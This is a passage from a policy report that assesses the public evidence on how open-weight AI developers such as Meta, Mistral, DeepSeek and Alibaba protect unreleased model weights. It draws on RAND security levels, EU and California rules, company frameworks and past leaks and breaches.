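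| Published framework or signed commitment | What the company intends | The company may not have done it |
| Silence | Almost nothing | Weak developers and discreet ones look the same |

Two common certificates are ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and SOC 2, an auditor's report on a company's controls. A company can obtain either for the service it sells to customers while leaving out the cluster where it trains its models, so anyone relying on a certificate should ask for the statement of what it covers. Neither tests resistance to an intelligence service.

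RAND uses official standards as lists of measures. For SL4 it refers to FedRAMP High, the strictest US rules for unclassified government cloud services, but a developer may apply the controls without being certified.

A lack of reported breaches is poor evidence that a developer is secure. In July 2024 The New York Times reported that an intruder had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of discussions about its technology. OpenAI had told its staff but not the public, so the breach went unreported for more than a year.

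### Who has promised or must disclose what

In August 2025, the European Commission published its first list of companies that had signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. It included Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta had announced in July that it would not sign, citing legal uncertainty. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Xiaomi and Nvidia were not on the list.

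Signatories accept the Code's security duties for weights, but the public learns little from this because they send their safety frameworks and model reports to the Commission's AI Office and publish summaries only where that helps to deal with the risks. The AI Act still requires a company that hasn't signed to protect models with systemic risk, and to show in some other way that it does.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires more openness. It applies to "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The operations total includes later training of an existing model, so a withheld model built from a very large published base would meet the computing threshold.

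These companies must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they keep insiders and outsiders from altering or transferring unreleased weights without permission. They may remove details to protect trade secrets or security, but must say what kind of information they removed and why. A company that makes materially false statements about following its framework can be fined.

The law is less demanding about thefts. A company has to report a theft of weights to the state as a "critical safety incident" only if the theft results in death or injury. The revenue threshold also exempts small laboratories, including the 200-person one in the earlier examples, however dangerous their models are.

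The open-weight developers Meta, Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and Nvidia joined later. Signatories promised to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for proprietary and unreleased weights. They did not name a level of protection or agree to let anyone inspect their safeguards.

### Meta's framework

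Meta has published more about its intentions than most open-weight developers. The policy it applied to its models in July 2026 was version 2 of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. This framework replaced the Frontier AI Framework, version 1.1 of which Meta adopted in February 2025 (Meta, 2025). In its announcement of 8 April, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta called the new policy "significantly updated and more rigorous".

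Both versions rate a model by how much it could contribute to a catastrophe, and link the protection of its weights to the rating:

| | Version 1.1 (2025) | Version 2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| High risk: weights | Only a core research team has access, with protections against theft | "Heightened access controls" and protections against theft |
| High risk: release | Not until safeguards reduce the risk to moderate | Only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
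| Critical risk: weights | Only a small number of experts have access, with protections as far as "technically feasible and commercially practicable" | Heightened access controls that senior managers oversee, with the same limit |
| Critical risk: development | Stop until adequate safeguards exist | Continue only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels" |

The newer version is in some ways looser about weights. Meta no longer says that only a core team or a few experts may have access, and it doesn't put a number on "heightened" controls. RAND's limit of 20 people who may copy the weights at SL3 is much easier to check. The new version covers more kinds of risk and describes model testing in more detail. A forum post about the 2025 policy, *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, criticised its commitments as very high-level, and that criticism still applies to the commitments on weights.

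Meta limits its promise to secure critical-risk models to what is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", but not its promise for high-risk ones. Taken literally, this makes the promise firmer for the less dangerous weights. "Technically feasible" is a realistic limit, since nobody can yet build an SL5 system. "Commercially practicable" lets Meta weigh protection against its business, but the wording doesn't specify who decides or how much of a burden on the business would justify weaker protection.

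At the cost estimated earlier, SL4 would be a small expense for a company of Meta's size, so money alone would be a poor reason not to adopt it. Disruption to research is the likelier obstacle. Meta says that the access limits a critical-risk model needs are "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because a broader team has to work with the model.

Version 2 adds two commitments that matter for a withheld model. Meta says the weights of the frontier models it releases under the framework meet a "baseline of controls" against theft and tampering by internal and external attackers. It also promises to summarize its weight security in the report on each frontier release. Protecting against both insiders and outsiders resembles the aim of SL3, but the framework's table of risk ratings doesn't tie the controls to a RAND level.

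### What the closed Muse models changed

Until 2026, Meta's best-known models were the Llama series, whose weights it published. On 8 April it launched Muse Spark, which Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes as a proprietary model and a clean break from Llama. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said the Muse family would also include new open models. Meta therefore has to secure Muse Spark's weights, as any open-weight developer must with a withheld model, but it also serves the model to the public.

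Meta's risk ratings make the problem urgent. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, rated the model without safeguards as high risk for chemical and biological weapons. By 9 July, the company could no longer rule out high risk in cybersecurity either, according to its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). The newer model solved 92.9 per cent of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, compared with 65.4 per cent for its predecessor. The cybersecurity rating changed in about ten weeks, far less time than a developer needs to move from SL2 to SL3.

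Meta concludes that the remaining risk is "moderate or lower" after safeguards, which include training the model to refuse, systems that block dangerous answers, and monitoring of users who keep trying to get them. On BioTIER, a set of requests related to biological weapons, the model refused or answered safely 97.7 per cent of the time. None of these safeguards would constrain someone who stole the weights, so the lower rating depends on nobody stealing them, and weight security is therefore part of the case for releasing the model.

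Meta also has a version that never received refusal training, called Muse Spark 1.1 Helpful, which it uses to measure the model's maximum capabilities. A thief who stole it would have no refusal training to remove, so a developer should protect such a version at least as well as the finished model and delete it when the tests are over.

The high rating covers two outcomes in particular: helping people with low or moderate skills make known weapons, and helping skilled groups make weapons as harmful as the worst known agents. Muse Spark 1.1 would therefore need SL3 or above, under the earlier argument about models that help novices. Meta's July report covers weight security in two sentences, which describe a "multi-pronged, lifecycle-driven framework" and refer to the April report for its main elements. They show that Meta has a programme, but not how well it would withstand an attack.

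Meta may now have training methods to protect as well as weights. Fortune (2026) reports Meta's claim that its new methods can produce a model as capable as Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power. A rival that learned these methods could train a similar model with similarly little computing power, without stealing any weights.

### Leaks and break-ins

Several incidents at developers that publish models, or build on published ones, are public knowledge:

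| Date | Organisation | What happened | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Nvidia | Intruders took employee logins and company secrets, and posted some online | Break-in |
| October 2022 | NovelAI | Private software and image models appeared online | Break-in to code repositories |
| March 2023 | Meta | The weights of LLaMA appeared as a public download | A leak after Meta gave outside researchers copies |
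| December 2023 | Meta and others | Security researchers found keys that could alter Llama 2's pages on Hugging Face | Developers had left the keys in public code |
| January 2024 | Mistral | A compressed copy of an older model appeared on Hugging Face | A customer's employee leaked it |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek | Security researchers found an open database of chats and secret keys | The database required no password |

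Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and gave copies to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta did not report a break-in, and press accounts suggested that a recipient had passed the files on. Meta had approved many people at many institutions, and any one of them could make the weights permanently public.

Mistral's leak had a similar cause. After a model called "miqu" appeared in late January 2024, chief executive Arthur Mensch said that an over-enthusiastic employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. He described it as a compressed and watermarked version of an old model, which Mistral had trained from Meta's Llama 2 and distributed quite openly. The compressed copy performed well enough to attract attention, and the watermark didn't prevent it from being posted online.

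Both companies had handed over full copies of their models. From SL2 upwards, RAND's benchmark forbids giving such copies to anyone but relevant employees. The leaks are therefore poor evidence about how well Meta or Mistral protected their own servers, but good evidence that a developer can't rely on recipients to keep a model private. Testing at the developer's own site would not have revealed that weakness.

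The DeepSeek case was a failure of the company's own systems. On 29 January 2025 the security firm Wiz reported that anyone on the internet could open one of DeepSeek's databases and run commands in it. The database held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz alerted the company. Wiz did not report any exposed model weights, and DeepSeek had already published its leading model. But RAND asks for access control on sensitive data even at SL1, and such keys can help an intruder reach better-protected systems.

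The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) says that no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed by December 2025. This is compatible with the LLaMA and Mistral leaks if "theft" means an attacker taking weights from the developer's systems. In both cases, the leaker, or someone close to them, probably had permission to hold the file. The intruders at Nvidia took company data, but nobody has shown that it included the weights of an advanced model.

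The NovelAI case is harder to classify. This small company sold access to a private image generator that it had made by further training Stable Diffusion, a published model. In October 2022 it confirmed that someone had broken into its code repositories, and its private models were soon circulating online. The company's notice mentioned software and source code but not weights, which may be why the case doesn't count as a confirmed theft. NovelAI's image generator also wasn't a frontier language model. Still, the case is the closest precedent for an open-weight developer, because intruders obtained private weights built on a public base model.

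The statement also goes only up to December 2025, so it does not cover the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a site where many developers keep private files.

These are only the public cases, and states hide their successful operations. The record is therefore better evidence about careless sharing than about the state operations that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop.

### The record by developer

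The table shows the highest level that the public evidence can reasonably support for each developer, whose real level may be higher. A certificate or a detailed security programme counts as support for SL1, which requires only ordinary good practice and internal reviews. SL2 also requires an outside firm to have tested the system that holds the weights.

| Developer | Main evidence | Highest level supported | Main unknown |
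|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Published framework with a baseline of controls for weights; LLaMA leak | SL1, with an aim close to SL3 | How the controls perform under attack |
| Mistral | Security certificates, EU Code and Seoul signatures; customer leak in 2024 | SL1 for the certified services | Whether the certificates cover training and private models |
| DeepSeek | Open database in 2025; signature on a Chinese industry pledge | Not established; the database fell below SL1 | What the company changed afterwards |
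| Alibaba | Many certificates for its cloud business | SL1 for the certified services | How it separates private Qwen models from other work |
| Moonshot | Published Kimi models; large outside shareholder | Not established | Who can reach unreleased weights |
| Z.ai | Seoul signature; state-linked investors | Not established | What influence the investors have over access |
| Xiaomi | Published MiMo models | Not established | Whether model weights are separate from its consumer business |
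| Nvidia | Published risk framework; break-in in 2022 | SL1 | How few people count as "essential" |
| OpenAI (contrast) | Security controls for its closed models; security certificate; break-in in 2023 | SL1, probably SL2 | Results of attacks on the systems with the weights |

A company whose security is "not established" may still be well protected but show its audit reports only to customers or regulators.

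**Mistral** is the European developer with the most at stake, because it publishes some models and sells others only as a service. It advertises ISO 27001 certification and a SOC 2 report. As a signatory of the EU Code, it has to show the AI Office its security goal for any model with systemic risk, even if the public never sees it. The 2024 leak involved a model Mistral had shared freely, so it is little evidence of how the company would treat one it considered dangerous.

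**DeepSeek** had the worst incident in this record involving a developer's own systems, though one exposed database can't show how it guards its training cluster. In December 2024 it joined other Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Zhipu, in a voluntary safety pledge covering testing and the security of data and infrastructure. Press reports in March 2025 said some DeepSeek employees faced restrictions on foreign travel. If true, this suggests that somebody in China considered their knowledge worth protecting, but the restrictions would do nothing to keep the Chinese state from getting the weights.

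**Alibaba** publishes many of its Qwen models but has kept others, such as Qwen3-Max, behind an API. Its cloud business holds many international certificates and presumably has a much larger security staff than a start-up. But its size also brings risks. In April 2023, Wiz described flaws in two of Alibaba Cloud's database services that could have let one customer reach other customers' data. Alibaba fixed them and said nobody had exploited them. Such flaws illustrate why RAND doesn't allow weights on machines shared with other customers at SL3.

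At SL4, RAND's benchmark includes vetting investors for outside influence, a concern at both Moonshot and Z.ai. Alibaba, a competitor in open-weight models, disclosed in 2024 that it had bought about 36 per cent of Moonshot, which made it one of the company's largest shareholders. Z.ai has raised money from funds linked to Chinese local governments. Neither fact shows that an investor has access to weights, but a partner about to entrust a model to either company should ask what rights the investors have and whether staff could refuse a request from them.

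**Xiaomi** makes phones, cars and household devices, and began publishing its MiMo models in 2025. Even excellent security work on its consumer products may do little to protect a model's weights. Useful evidence would show that the weights are on a separate network with its own accounts.

**Nvidia** says in its framework that when a model shows frontier capabilities before release, the company will initially restrict access to the weights to essential personnel and apply rigorous security protocols. This is close to what a withheld model needs, but the commitment includes no number, named attacker or test. The 2022 break-in was four years ago, and Nvidia may have changed a good deal since. Other developers rely on Nvidia's chips for confidential computing, so a theft of its design secrets could weaken their protection too.

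**OpenAI**, by contrast, had guarded its main models for years when it published the gpt-oss models in August 2025. It had postponed the release in July to run more safety tests, and chief executive Sam Altman pointed out that the company couldn't take the weights back. For those weeks, gpt-oss was a withheld model at a company already organised to keep secrets, whereas most open-weight developers would have to build that organisation after deciding to withhold a model.

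### Whether companies should disclose more

One objection is that a well-protected developer would reveal little about its security. RAND wants a developer at SL4 to treat the important details of its weight security as sensitive, store documents about it securely, and discuss it only in secure places. A company that published its network plans to reassure the public would be helping attackers. By this argument, the lack of public evidence for any developer above SL2 is what one would expect if some of them were well protected.

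That is right about details, but less so about results. An attacker gains little from learning that a named firm attacked the system in June with employee logins, reached none of the weights, and found two flaws that the company has repaired. A developer could also publish which class of attacker it aims to stop, roughly how many people can copy the weights, and any confirmed loss. RAND accepts that companies can't share everything, but warns that one security team's idiosyncratic view shouldn't be the only check when the harm would fall on the public.

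A developer with weak protection has a better reason to keep quiet, because admitting that it meets only SL2 while holding a dangerous model would invite attacks. It could instead show its test results to a regulator or a prospective host under a confidentiality agreement. It should not publicly claim a level it hasn't tested.

Closed developers don't disclose much more. When Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had more than 100 security controls, including limits on outgoing data and two-person approval for access to the weights. It also said these measures were not meant to stop state attackers or the most sophisticated insiders. This is more specific than Meta's description of its framework, but it is still Anthropic's own account.

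Thiergart said in 2025 that companies do not publicly state their security levels, and that researchers sometimes still kept weights on laptops. RAND's benchmark forbids keeping weights on laptops from SL2 upwards, so any company where this happened was at SL1 for those copies, regardless of its security elsewhere. An undated forum summary, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, puts most AI laboratories at SL2 to SL3. The two claims are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different companies or different copies, and neither is supported by an audit. Outsiders can't verify that the average closed developer has better security than the average open one, though closed developers have had longer to practise keeping weights private.
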